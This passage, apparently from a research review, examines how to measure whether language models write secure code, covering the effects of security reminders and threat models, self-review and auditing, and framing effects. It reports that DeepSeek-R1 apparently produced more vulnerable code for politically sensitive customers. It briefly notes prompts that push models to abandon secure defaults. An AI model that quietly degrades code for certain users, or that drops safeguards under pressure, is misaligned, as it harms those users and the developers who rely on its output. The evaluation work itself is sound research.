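The exact hints in SusVibes only told the agent to pay attention to certain CWE entries, and equally exact hints can help much more on some tasks than on others. For the Django task, a warning about timing differences would help only if the agent also examined how the rest of the login code treats unknown usernames. In a task from Wagtail, a system for managing website content, an agent wrote a function that turned an editor's links into HTML without checking the address. An attacker with an editor's account could store a link that begins with `javascript:` and runs a script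 when an administrator clicks it. A warning about cross-site scripting, the name for this kind of attack, would lead the agent almost directly to the line that needs a check.

### When another model names the risks

Xu, Wu and colleagues obtained much larger gains in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026). They argue that models often have the knowledge to write secure code but do not apply it unless something draws attention to the relevant risk. In their system, BRACE, a selector model (Gemma 4 31B) reads the task and lists weaknesses that could arise. BRACE checks the list against the CWE catalogue and adds the official descriptions and remedies to the original request. A second model then writes the code.

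CyberNative is a dataset of short programming questions that each come with a safe and an unsafe answer. On these questions, 17.8% of the programs written by four small open-weight models were safe with no reminder, 33.9% with a generic reminder, and 91.2% with BRACE, averaged over C++, Java and Python.

Xu and colleagues tested whether a longer, sterner prompt might have produced some of this gain regardless of its content. They replaced the selected weaknesses with random ones from the same catalogue, keeping the format and the number of entries. The safe share was 44.2%, about 10 points above the generic reminder and 47 below BRACE, which suggests that most of the gain depended on naming the right risks. This is close to the test proposed earlier, in which an evaluator increases the motive without adding useful information. It is imperfect because irrelevant warnings may also distract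 a model from the relevant danger.

The share of safe code peaked when the prompt named three to five weaknesses, and for C++ it fell below 40% when the prompt named 100.

### Can a model choose the risks for itself?

A larger model had spotted the risks for the small models, so the 91.2% does not show what they could do alone. In the terms of the previous section, it measures intrinsic rather than natural capability. Xu and colleagues also tested a form of self-review in which each small model wrote a draft, listed what might be wrong with it, and then rewrote it. This reached 54.9%, better than the generic reminder but well short of BRACE, so the models could evidently find some of their own flaws. The two methods differ in more than who finds the risk, since BRACE also supplies official remedies and acts before any code exists.

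Xu and colleagues separately measured how well different models select risks. On the 119 CWEval tasks, Gemma 4 31B had the correct weakness among its first three suggestions 58% of the time, compared with 33% for Qwen3 8B, 28% for Qwen3 14B, 22% for Gemma 3 12B and 9% for Gemma 3 4B. These figures are slightly harsh because they count closely related catalogue entries as wrong. Accepting direct parents and children of the correct entry as well raised Gemma 4 31B's result to 69%. The small models would still have been much worse at selecting risks than the model that helped them.

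Gemma 4 31B was also one of the models that wrote code, and in those runs it followed its own list of risks. With ten attempts at each CWEval task, it produced a secure and working program at least once on 72 of the 119 tasks with no reminder, 94 with a generic reminder, and 98 with its own risks. The generic reminder was therefore enough for 22 of the 26 additional tasks. On the Python, JavaScript and Go tasks from BaxBench, with one attempt each, its secure-and-working rate rose from 33.8% with no reminder to 37.3% with a generic reminder and 42.2% with its own risks. A large model can write itself a useful hint, but the benefit is modest, and the catalogue's remedies may account for part of it.

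### What "safe" meant in the BRACE study

On CyberNative, Xu and colleagues judged each program with a small language model trained to distinguish the dataset's safe answers from its unsafe ones, and did not run any security tests. The model was right 95.5% of the time on programs from the dataset, but only 83.8% on 142 generated Python programs that people had labelled. It missed 13 of the 60 vulnerable ones. The model may also have learned to recognise surface features of secure code, such as a call to a well-known safe function, and BRACE's prompts encourage that kind of code. This would inflate the scores, although the researchers did not test for it.

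They also did not check whether the CyberNative programs worked. One task asks for a C++ program that stores "This is a long string" in an array of 20 characters and copies it into an array of 10 with `strcpy`, a function that does not check for space. The program written without BRACE follows these instructions and counts as unsafe, but a standard C++ compiler rejects it because the text alone has 21 characters. The program written with BRACE counts as safe, but it shortens the text and copies only as much as fits, so it does not print what the user asked for.

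This task also shows a problem with the default scores. The user explicitly requested `strcpy`, so a model that used it may have been following the instruction. Xu and colleagues argue that an assistant should keep the intended behaviour and replace dangerous details, which is a reasonable standard. But a low score under that standard partly measures how literally the model follows the request, and a reminder changes the request by allowing the model to depart from the literal instructions.

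### Why the results differ so much

The table below lists the main results. The last row is from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest are from Xu and colleagues. The CyberNative figures are shares of code judged safe, while the other figures are rates of code that is both secure and working.

| Benchmark and models | Scoring | No reminder | Generic reminder | Named weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
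| CyberNative, four small open models | Classifier | 17.8% | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models | Classifier | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, the same four small models | Tests, best of ten attempts | 41.6% | 51.3% | 61.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | Tests and attacks, one attempt | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | Tests, one attempt | Not tried | 11.8% | 15.1% |

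Scoring appears to make a large difference. For the same four small models, naming the weaknesses improved on the generic reminder by 57 points on CyberNative but only 10 on CWEval. Both benchmarks use short tasks, so task size cannot explain much of the gap. CWEval requires the same program to pass both functional and security tests, so code that only looks careful or no longer works gets no credit. The benchmarks differ in other ways too. CyberNative includes requests for unsafe functions, and CWEval allows ten attempts, which raises the starting score and leaves less room for improvement.

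Task size probably explains much of the weak response in SusVibes. In a ten-line program, there may be only one place where a buffer can overflow, so naming the weakness also reveals where it is. In a large project, the agent must find the place and learn what the surrounding code requires. SusVibes offers some direct evidence. With the generic reminder, 20 of the agent's 87 working solutions were secure when the reference solution changed a single file, compared with 2 of 19 when it changed several. These counts are small, and tasks that span several files may be harder in other ways.

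It is less clear how much the content of the hint matters. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes from earlier studies, mostly of short tasks, that prompts about specific weaknesses consistently outperform generic ones. The largest effect it reports, a 94.5% reduction in vulnerabilities, came from a prompt that combined remedies for the particular weakness with general security rules and advice for the programming language. That prompt gave far more help than the catalogue entries in SusVibes. Yet when Xu and colleagues removed the descriptions and remedies from BRACE and left just the names of the weaknesses, the average safe share fell only from 91.2% to 88.0%, so a name was usually enough, at least on short tasks.

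Models also differ in how much security guidance they need. On CyberNative, the generic reminder accounted for about a fifth of the total improvement between no reminder and BRACE for the small open models, and about 85% for the commercial models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Both groups started with similarly low scores and ended with similarly high ones, but the commercial models could mostly identify the relevant risk once asked for security, while the small ones needed to be told what it was. An evaluator who looked only at default behaviour would have missed this difference.

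The result from Xu and colleagues also complicates the BaxBench result about reasoning models. They turned off the optional reasoning step in the commercial models, and the generic reminder still worked very well. On short tasks with familiar weaknesses, a strong model may not need to reason at length to choose the right defence.

### What a successful hint proves

A single secure result after a hint is weak evidence that the model was already able to write the code securely, because results also vary between runs by chance. The evaluator needs repeated runs with and without the hint, along with a functional test to confirm that the fixed program is usable.

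The evaluator also has to subtract whatever the hint contributed. A hint that only names SQL injection leaves the model to work out the defence, while one that includes a database query with the correct syntax gives away most of the answer. BRACE's test with names alone shows that, on average, the models did not need the written remedies, though there were exceptions. On C++ tasks, Qwen3 8B rose from 73.2% with names alone to 94.4% with the full text, so the remedies may have taught it something. Gemma 3 4B fell from 86.6% to 57.0%, so an evaluator who had tried only the full text would have underestimated what that model could do.

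A model can also pass a security test by recalling a known fix rather than working one out. Benchmarks such as SusVibes draw on public projects whose fixes are online, and a model may have seen them in training. In *Recall, Not Reasoning*, Compagna (2026) reports that recalled fixes from the original projects inflated some agents' scores on a security benchmark. Compagna writes for Endor Labs, which sells software security tools. If a hint helps a model remember a particular fix, the model's success does not show that it could defend a new program against the same weakness.

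With these precautions, success with an exact hint shows that the model can implement the defence. A developer who knows little about security also needs the model to find the danger, and success with a generic reminder is better evidence that it can.

Failure despite a reminder is also unreliable evidence that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the only model in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that did not gain at least 15 points from the reminder. It also responded least to the generic reminder among the six commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested. On Python tasks, its safe share was 10.6% by default and 58.5% with the reminder, but 97.2% when BRACE named the risks. Even allowing for the classifier's errors, much of the apparent lack of knowledge was probably a failure to find the relevant risk.

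Failure with an exact hint is also ambiguous when the hint is only a catalogue entry. For the Django task, an evaluator could add increasingly specific hints. One request might mention timing differences, the next might say that response times must not reveal which accounts exist, and another might point to the code that handles unknown usernames. If the agent succeeds only when pointed to that code, it knew the defence but had failed to look in the right place. If its code still returns early, the evaluator can ask for a dummy hash. An agent that cannot write one has an implementation problem, which a security reminder is unlikely to fix.

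## Security knowledge that models have but do not use

A hint can give the model some of the knowledge that the evaluator is trying to detect. To avoid this, evaluators can give the model a different task, such as reviewing a program or choosing between two versions of it, and compare the result with the code the model writes by default.

A model has a default habit if it shows knowledge of a weakness in one task but regularly leaves out the defence in another. For example, a model might hash passwords with plain SHA-256 but, when shown the same line, explain that the hash should be salted and slow. Xu and colleagues call such knowledge latent. To establish a habit, the evaluator has to test the same model on the same weakness in both tasks, and the omission has to recur, since a single omission could be chance. The model must also be able to write the defence; otherwise the problem is capability.

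### Asking a model to review its own code

In *Broken by Default*, Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux tried to prove that flaws were real before testing whether models could recognise them. They used COBALT, a tool from their own company, to check 3,500 programs that seven models wrote for 500 prompts. COBALT first searches for a risky pattern, such as the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* integers of four bytes each. It then writes the condition for a flaw as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make the formula true.

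In 32-bit arithmetic, results of 2³² or more wrap around and start again from zero. Z3 therefore checks whether any *n* makes *n* × 4 smaller than *n*. It finds *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, for which the product, 2³² + 4, wraps around to 4. The program would reserve four bytes and then try to store more than a billion integers there.

A concrete input is better evidence than a suspicious pattern, and Z3 found one for 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 programs that COBALT flagged. But the proof holds only if the assumptions in the formula do. This *n* would not wrap around on most current machines, which use 64 bits for memory sizes. Blain and Noiseux also built test programs for seven selected flaws, and six of the programs failed as predicted.

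The review experiment used 89 programs that five models had written from 50 prompts, all with flaws that Z3 had proved. Each model was asked for a security review of each program it had written. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%) as vulnerable, ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to all 17 for Mistral Large. Yet on the same 50 prompts, an instruction to write secure code had lowered the vulnerability rate by only 4 percentage points. The instruction told the models to guard against integer overflow, but the results for memory allocation hardly changed.

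Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not apply it when they write code. They attribute this to the "generation prior", the tendencies a model learns from its training data. Most C code on the internet multiplies sizes without checking for overflow, so the models do the same. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish it, because a model that recognises an overflow may still be unable to add a correct check. The five models were also fairly old. Reminders have much larger effects on newer models, which suggests that an instruction can often override the learned tendencies.

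### What false alarms do to a recognition rate

Every program in that review was vulnerable, so there is no false-alarm rate to set against the 78.7%. A model that knew nothing about security and called 79% of programs vulnerable at random would flag about 32 of 40 vulnerable programs, which looks like good recognition, but also about 47 of 60 secure ones. Mistral Large's perfect score could reflect excellent judgement or a tendency to flag any program. This objection applies less to the 69.9% that Sun and colleagues measured, because their agents had to identify the particular flaw they had introduced.

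In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They collected 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks with functional and security tests, and had GPT-5.6 Sol review a sample of the programs from six of those models. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 21% of the working but insecure programs at a false-alarm rate of 12%. Static analysers flagged 18% at the same false-alarm rate.

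GPT-5.6 Sol may have known more about security than this poor result suggests. Some of the tests enforce a limit that the task never mentions and that no reviewer could infer from the code. The model did better when it compared programs written for the same task. In groups that contained both secure and insecure working programs, it picked a secure one 68% of the time, against 53% for a random choice. It also ranked the vulnerable statement first in 70% of insecure programs, although that sample included only flaws that static analysers could locate. A yes-or-no review therefore measures both the model's knowledge and its readiness to flag code as insecure, and comparing programs within a task removes much of the effect of that readiness.

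### Scoring code under two kinds of review

Rahman and colleagues also developed a method that uses a model's probabilities instead of asking it for a verdict. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and give every possible next token a probability. The researchers remove the comments from a finished program, show it to an auditor model, and instruct the model to review the code for security and reproduce it unchanged if nothing needs fixing. They then feed it the original program one token at a time, instead of letting it write its own version, and record the probability it gives to each token. Where the auditor would have changed the code, the original token gets a low probability.

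They then repeat the process with an instruction to review the code for readability and style. The audit pressure on token *c*ₜ is the difference

*d*ₜ = log *p*(*c*ₜ | style review) − log *p*(*c*ₜ | security review),

where both probabilities also depend on the task, the program and the tokens before *c*ₜ. The subtraction cancels changes that any reviewer might make, such as renaming a variable, and leaves those specific to security.

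One example is the web calculator that passes a visitor's expression to `eval()`, this time in a program by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. After the word `eval`, the auditor gave the program's next token a probability of 51% under the style instruction and less than 1% under the security instruction, where it gave a higher probability to `(ast`, the start of a call to Python's safer parser. The audit pressure *d*ₜ is therefore at least ln(0.51/0.01), or about 3.9. If the security reviewer has all the style reviewer's reasons to edit plus independent ones, the chance that a security fix begins at this token is 1 − e^(−*d*ₜ), here at least 98%.

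Rahman and colleagues score a statement by adding up the positive values of its tokens. A missing check has no tokens, so the positive values appear on the code that follows the gap. A program's score is that of its highest-scoring statement. Summing over the whole program would penalize long programs, and secure programs tend to be longer because they contain more checks.

A fixed auditor, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had the highest accuracy, picking a secure program in 74% of the groups that contained both secure and insecure ones. Because this result reflects the auditor's knowledge rather than the writer's, self-audits are the relevant evidence about default habits. When the 11 open-weight models each audited their own code, they picked a secure program 67.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice.

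Qwen2.5-Coder-7B picked a secure program from its own attempts 76% of the time, compared with 53% by chance. The 1.5B version did so 50% of the time, slightly below chance. Yet the smaller model's scores ranked the vulnerable statement first in 41% of its insecure programs, four times the rate for a random order. Its scores seem to contain some information about where the vulnerability is, but too little to identify which program is secure.

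### Flaws that recur

The choice between attempts covers only tasks on which a model wrote both secure and insecure code, and such tasks were uncommon. Each model made three attempts at a task at each temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, so each program had at most two siblings from the same model, task and temperature. Of the 14,495 working but insecure programs, 86% had only insecure siblings. Even with so few siblings, chance cannot explain that figure. About 37% of all working programs were insecure, so if flaws were randomly distributed, two siblings would both be insecure only about 14% of the time.

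In the newest models in the study, 6% of working programs from Claude Opus 5 and 8% from GPT-5.6 Sol were insecure, compared with 24–60% for the open-weight models. But the figures for the two frontier models come from only 80 tasks, while the open-weight range comes from all 899. When either frontier model did write an insecure program, its other programs for the same task were usually insecure too.

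Recurrence shows that the flaws are not random slips, but it doesn't show that the model knew better. A model that had never learned about salts would leave them out every time. Rahman and colleagues' test of locating flaws gives better evidence of knowledge, because it includes programs whose siblings were all insecure. When the open-weight models scored their own insecure code, the vulnerable statement ranked first in 51% of programs, compared with 9% for a random order.

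### Choosing between two versions of a function

*TOSSS* (Damie, Makhanu and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition with human-written functions from real projects. It asked 14 models to choose between the versions of a function from just before and just after a security fix, using 500 pairs in C or C++ and 500 in Java. In one pair, from the networking software MiniUPnP, the function copies an internet address. The fixed version differs only in checking that the source address exists. Without that check, an attacker could crash the program.

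When asked only which version they preferred, the models chose the fixed one in 75.6% of C/C++ pairs and 74.0% of Java pairs on average. Scores for C/C++ ranged from 48.0% for Mistral Large 2512 to 87.8% for GLM-5. Since guessing gives 50%, these figures overstate how often the models recognised the fix. If a model recognises the fix in a share *k* of pairs and guesses on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. The average of 75.6% then corresponds to recognising about half the fixes, and GPT-5.4's 86.6% to about 73%.

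Asking for the more secure version raised the averages only to 77.7% and 77.0%, a much smaller effect than generic reminders had on the commercial models in Xu and colleagues' study. The models and tasks differ, but the side-by-side format probably also explains part of the contrast. It highlights the line that differs, so the model does not have to find the risk on its own. The model also does not have to understand the flaw, since one that simply chose the code with more checks would do well on pairs like the one from MiniUPnP.

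Codestral 2508, a coding model, scored lower when the prompt mentioned security, falling from 68.0% to 60.8% on C/C++ and from 64.6% to 58.0% on Java. An evaluator who used only the security prompt would have underestimated the model's ability to recognise fixes.

Damie and colleagues argue that a model must be able to select secure code before it can write it, because a model that cannot identify the more secure of two versions is unlikely to produce it. If they are right, a low selection score is evidence of limited capability. A high score is only weak evidence of what the model will write by default.

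### Which version does a model find more probable?

Melo, Reis and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (2026), reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with 2,516 similar pairs. They measured the probabilities that six models gave to the code before and after each fix, rather than asking the models to choose, and reported a bias towards insecure code in about 92% of cases.

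The 92% is the share of pairs in which at least one of three measures favoured the vulnerable version. The measures are the code's total log-probability, its average probability per token, and the model's uncertainty about each next token. The total log-probability favoured the vulnerable version in about 84–85% of pairs, but the average per token favoured the secure version in about 75%.

Length probably explains much of this disagreement. Each additional token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1, and the fixed versions were longer by 71 to 136 tokens on average, depending on the model's tokenizer. Suppose a vulnerable version has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each, while the fixed version has 175 tokens with a typical probability of 0.6 each. The fixed version's tokens are typically more probable, but its total log-probability is −89, compared with −69 for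 the vulnerable version, so the fixed version as a whole is hundreds of millions of times less probable.

Melo and colleagues respond that the difference in length hardly correlates with which version a model favours (−0.08 for CodeLlama-7B). This does not rule out an effect of length. If most fixes are longer, and even a modest addition lowers the total, the size of the addition will predict little. Comparing only pairs of equal length would be a better control.

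They also defend the total on the grounds that it determines what a model writes. The total gives the probability of writing one exact text, but a developer can add a missing check in many ways. The relevant measure is the combined probability of all the secure versions, which could exceed that of the vulnerable one even if each secure version is improbable by itself. A model also generates code one token at a time and never compares two finished programs.

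The results also do not describe the assistants that developers use. The six models had between 3 and 13 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. The study is stronger evidence that vulnerable code is easy for such models to continue than that they prefer it 92% of the time. A more direct test of a default habit would be to have one model choose between the versions in each pair and then write the function from a description.

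### Is recognising a flaw easier than avoiding it?

A sceptic could accept that models recognise many of their own flaws and still deny that they have a default habit of writing insecure code. A reviewer examines a finished program knowing that the subject is security, while a writer has to design the feature, meet the request and foresee attacks at the same time. Even a model that tried equally hard at both jobs might catch flaws in review that it would not have avoided when writing.

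The strength of this objection depends on the flaw. It is weak for password storage, where the secure version is one line long. A model that can explain why SHA-256 is too fast and can call bcrypt correctly has no further difficulty writing the function. The objection is much stronger for the Django login code, where the secure version depends on how other parts of the program treat unknown usernames. Much of the difficulty there is finding the right function to examine, which a reviewer looking at that function has already done.

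To find out whether a model can fix a particular flaw it recognizes, an evaluator can ask it to review its own code and then rewrite it. If the new program passes both the functional and the security tests, the model could fix the flaw without outside help. Xu and colleagues' small models produced safe code more often when they revised their drafts than when they wrote code after a generic reminder, so they could use at least some of what they recognized. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini broke many programs when it revised them, a failure that a test of review alone would not detect.

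### Plans that name the missing defence

A model's plan for the code it is about to write gives stronger evidence than a later review. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a study that tested four recent models in their developers' own agent programs. Checkmarx, which sells software-security tools, initiated and funded the study. Checkmarx states in *Capability Without Security* that The Weather Report kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions.

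Kabanov used CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short programs, and the 200-task version of SusVibes that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first released. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that people once built insecurely. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote working code for 83–95% of the SusVibes tasks, and 65–75% of that code contained the original vulnerability. This vulnerability rate is far higher than the 6–8% that Rahman and colleagues found for other frontier models on short tasks, partly because of how the SusVibes tasks were chosen.

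The table gives the results of Kabanov's interventions on SusVibes, as reported in Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs*. A threat model is a written account of how an attacker might misuse a feature and what would prevent it.

| Addition to the request | Result | Tokens used, relative to coding alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24–36% secure and working | 1 |
| One-line security reminder | 1–8 points more security | Not given |
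| Maximum reasoning effort | No gain in security, half as many working programs | Not given |
| Threat model before coding | 43–49% secure and working | About 2 |
| Threat model, then security review | 47–56% secure and working | About 2.5 |

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a much higher cost for the extra steps, four to five times that of generating code alone. The two accounts agree on the security results.

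Kabanov examined failures and found cases in which an agent had named the exact defence in its threat model and then written code without it. This comes close to the definition of a default habit, since the model that wrote the code had identified both the weakness and the remedy for the same feature in the same session. It also answers part of the sceptic's objection, because the agent had no flawed code to look at when it named the defence. Lagonsin reports that this happened in "several audited cases", which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

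Some of those failures may still have been due to a lack of capability. An agent can plan to validate a file path and then write a check that an attacker can evade. An audit should therefore separate plans the agent ignored from plans it carried out badly. It should also consider the length of the plan, since an agent that lists ten possible defences has not necessarily recognised the one the feature needs.

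The threat-modelling result better shows how often models leave knowledge unused. The step adds no outside information, yet it raised each model's secure-and-working rate by at least 7 and at most 25 points, judging from the ends of the two ranges. On the tasks behind this gain, the models could find the risk and write the defence but did not do so by default. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Checkmarx describes the totals as cumulative. If models kept credit for tasks they solved at an earlier stage, part of the gain came from having more attempts.

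More reasoning had no such benefit, though this finding is tentative because Kabanov tried maximum effort only in a spot check. It suggests that the models needed their attention directed to attackers more than they needed time to think. Even after a threat model and a review, the models produced no secure, working solution for about half the tasks. Those failures could come from missing knowledge, poor implementation, or habits that neither step changed.

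### Habits that are not flaws

A stable default can also be a good one. In April 2026, Ong and Vikati tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 for *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*. Each agent built the same web application three times in each of two frameworks, for a total of 12 sessions. The prompts asked for registration and login but did not say how to store passwords.

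Claude Code used bcrypt in all six of its sessions, and Codex never did. In Python, Codex used PBKDF2, which repeats an ordinary hash, with 210,000 repetitions and a random salt. In Node.js, which runs JavaScript on a server, it used scrypt, which makes each guess at a password take more memory as well as more time. Ong and Vikati consider all these methods sound. An evaluator who counted calls to bcrypt would have given Codex zero for password storage, even though it never made the SHA-256 error.

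Twelve sessions are enough to show that the agents differ. If both had the same tendency, all six uses of bcrypt would come from one agent only about one time in 460. The sample is too small to show that either agent always behaves this way, since an agent that used bcrypt 80% of the time would still use it in all six sessions about a quarter of the time. The habits may also come from the products rather than the models. Each product adds its own instructions and tools, and one that encouraged standard packages could produce the same preference for bcrypt.

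Codex was less consistent with login tokens, the signed strings that show a user has logged in. In two sessions it wrote its own token code instead of using a library. The Node.js version compared signatures with a function that takes the same time whether or not they match. The Python version used the ordinary `==` operator instead of the safe equivalent, `hmac.compare_digest()`. The `==` operator can reveal through small timing differences how much of a forged signature is correct, although this is difficult to exploit over a network. The agent could evidently write the defence in one language but left it out in the other. With only one example of each, this could be a habit, a gap in its knowledge of Python, or chance.

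Both agents also left out protections that the prompts did not request. The code from all 12 sessions blocked attempts to reach files outside the permitted folder, but none of it limited repeated login attempts, and only three sessions produced code that rejected weak passwords. Login limits are common, and both agents could probably write one. Ong and Vikati never asked for one, so the omission could reflect a default habit, a lack of knowledge, or a decision to build only what the developer specified. Asking for the limit later in the same sessions would have shown whether the agents could add it.

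## Prompt wording and context that do not mention security

A request's wording or context can change the vulnerability rate of the generated code without adding any security information. This is called a framing effect, and it excludes the effect of security reminders, which give the model information about what the developer wants.

In the earlier request for a function that stores passwords, the developer might add that the site belongs to a bakery in Lisbon. This context is irrelevant because a bakery needs the same slow, salted hash as anyone else. An unclear request, such as "make the user stuff save properly", is different because the model has to guess what the code should do, and some insecure results will be wrong guesses about the task.

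A developer might also explicitly ask for an unsafe method, as in the CyberNative task that called for `strcpy`. The insecure result then partly reflects obedience rather than a framing effect. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) found that such requirements easily override secure defaults. Prompts that presented security as an obstacle to flexibility succeeded against GPT-5.2-chat 98.1% of the time. The unsafe preference can also come from the assistant's memory. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), stored preferences carried over to reworded requests and to other tasks involving the same insecure pattern.

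### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The best-known report of a framing effect concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The plain version described a helpful assistant that generates code. The others added a customer, a place or a group, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, giving 250 responses per system prompt and 30,250 per model. It ran the downloadable model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

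R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the plain prompt and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs in 250. The second rate is 1.43 times the first, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

A language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human graded 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale, and the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. The 9% error rate is larger than the 8-point effect, but errors that are equally common in every setting would mostly shrink the difference between settings. Errors could create a difference only if the grading model graded code for Tibet more harshly than other code, for instance because the program's comments mentioned Tibet.

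CrowdStrike also tested other models and describes three of them: two Western open models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters, and a smaller version of R1, which often showed even larger effects. It gives no figures for how the Western models' vulnerability rates changed with the political terms, but reports that these models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while R1 refused 45% of the time.

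### The problem of 120 comparisons

In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare, 2025), Uren objects that CrowdStrike may have picked its most egregious results. CrowdStrike's report gives a vulnerability rate for an industrial control system in Tibet, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet alone.

This objection matters because so many settings were tested. When 120 settings are compared with the baseline at the usual 5% significance threshold, about six would appear significant even if context had no effect. The baseline is also uncertain, since a measured 19% in 250 responses could easily come from a true rate of 21%. If the true rate were 21% in every setting, the highest of the 121 measured rates would typically reach about 27% by chance. This calculation treats the responses as independent, but every setting used the same 50 tasks, so the real variation may be smaller.

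CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet produced statistically significant increases, but it reports no correction for the number of comparisons. If the significant results cluster among politically sensitive terms, that is evidence against chance, because chance would also produce significant results for retailers and car makers. A better test would pool all the settings that mention a sensitive group and compare them with all the neutral ones, giving a single comparison with thousands of responses on each side.

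The plain prompt is also the wrong baseline for measuring the effect of the word "Tibet", because the prompt with that word mentioned an industrial control system too. The Washington Post had published figures from the same testing programme two months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of the code for industrial control systems had flaws when the request named no group. If the two reports use the same data, adding "Tibet" raised the rate by only 4.4 points, or 11 programs in 250, which could easily be chance.

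The same article reports a much larger effect for the militant group Islamic State. R1's code for the group's control systems was flawed 42.1% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance. But R1 refused 61% of requests for Islamic State, so the code it did write may have come from a different mix of tasks. The context is also relevant in one sense, since a model has good reason not to help a terrorist group.

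### Less secure code or worse code in general

In one example, CrowdStrike asked R1 for code that handles PayPal payments. With the plain prompt, R1 wrote a secure version. When the prompt described the customer as a financial institution in Tibet, R1 hard-coded secret values and read user data insecurely, but the code was also not valid PHP. A model that writes broken code has become worse at the whole task, and weaker security may be just one symptom.

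To separate a security effect from a general decline, an evaluator has to check whether functional correctness falls too. The table shows two invented outcomes for 100 tasks.

| Request | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Added context, general decline | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| Added context, security effect | 80 | 45 | 44% |

The secure-and-working rate falls by 15 points in both cases. In the first, the model writes fewer working programs, but those that work are as secure as before. In the second, it writes as many working programs as before but leaves out more defences.

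Prompt wording can lower a model's general coding performance. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems with 27 combinations of output format, assigned role and urgency. They measured only whether the code worked. For GPT-4o-mini, requiring JSON output, assigning an expert role and asking for thoroughness together lowered the pass rate by 12.2 points more than the sum of their separate effects predicted. The newer GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and the reasoning model o3-mini did better when required to follow a format. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the general decline on one model and subtract it from another's results.

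*Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with prompts based on the ways people influence colleagues, such as flattery, appeals to friendship and threats. The pressure prompt warned of "very negative consequences" if the work was not up to standard, and correctness and security were both lower with such wording. This looks more like a general decline than a specific effect on security. Many of the tasks were programming puzzles that offer little to attack, and the static analyser raised too few medium- and high-severity warnings to compare in the qualitative analysis.

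CrowdStrike gives no functional pass rates, so its 8.2-point difference could be either kind of effect. Its other main example suggests an effect specific to security. When asked for a website for a Uyghur community, R1 built a complete, working app that never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. Over repeated runs, 35% of the apps hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. A request for a football fan club's site led to milder flaws. However, the two requests may have differed in more than the name of the group, and CrowdStrike deliberately combined several sensitive terms in the Uyghur prompt.

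### Industry context with better controls

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) is a cleaner test of irrelevant context. It adapts nine tasks, each prone to a different weakness, to eight industries, including healthcare, banking and nuclear power. One version of each task changes only the terms, so that a database becomes a patient database, and another adds background about the project. Six models produced code that the researchers could check with static analysers.

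The analysers flagged 14.0% of programs from the neutral prompts, 13.2% when only the terms changed, and 11.4% with the full industry context. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no single industry differed significantly even before correction for eight comparisons. Prompts about online shops and education, added as a placebo, gave 10.5%. About 97–98% of the programs in each main condition were well formed, so the lower rates were not due to a large rise in empty or broken code. This check did not establish that the programs did what the prompts asked.

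Added context can also easily change the task, as it did in the full industry prompts. In the file-access task, the neutral request let the caller choose the base folder, while the industry version specified a fixed one. The flagged share fell from 16% to 1.4%, but some of that drop may have occurred because an attacker controls less of the file path when the folder is fixed.

The null result is weaker than the number of programs suggests. Only three of the nine tasks produced any warnings, and one of them, loading stored data, accounted for 410 of the 515 warnings. The models used an unsafe Python function in every neutral version of that task, so context could not have raised the rate. Human reviewers also found vulnerabilities in 24 of 90 programs from tasks with no warnings. With about 240 programs per industry, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 9 points or more, slightly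 larger than CrowdStrike's 8.2. It also provides little evidence about DeepSeek-R1, which returned code for only 43% of the prompts.

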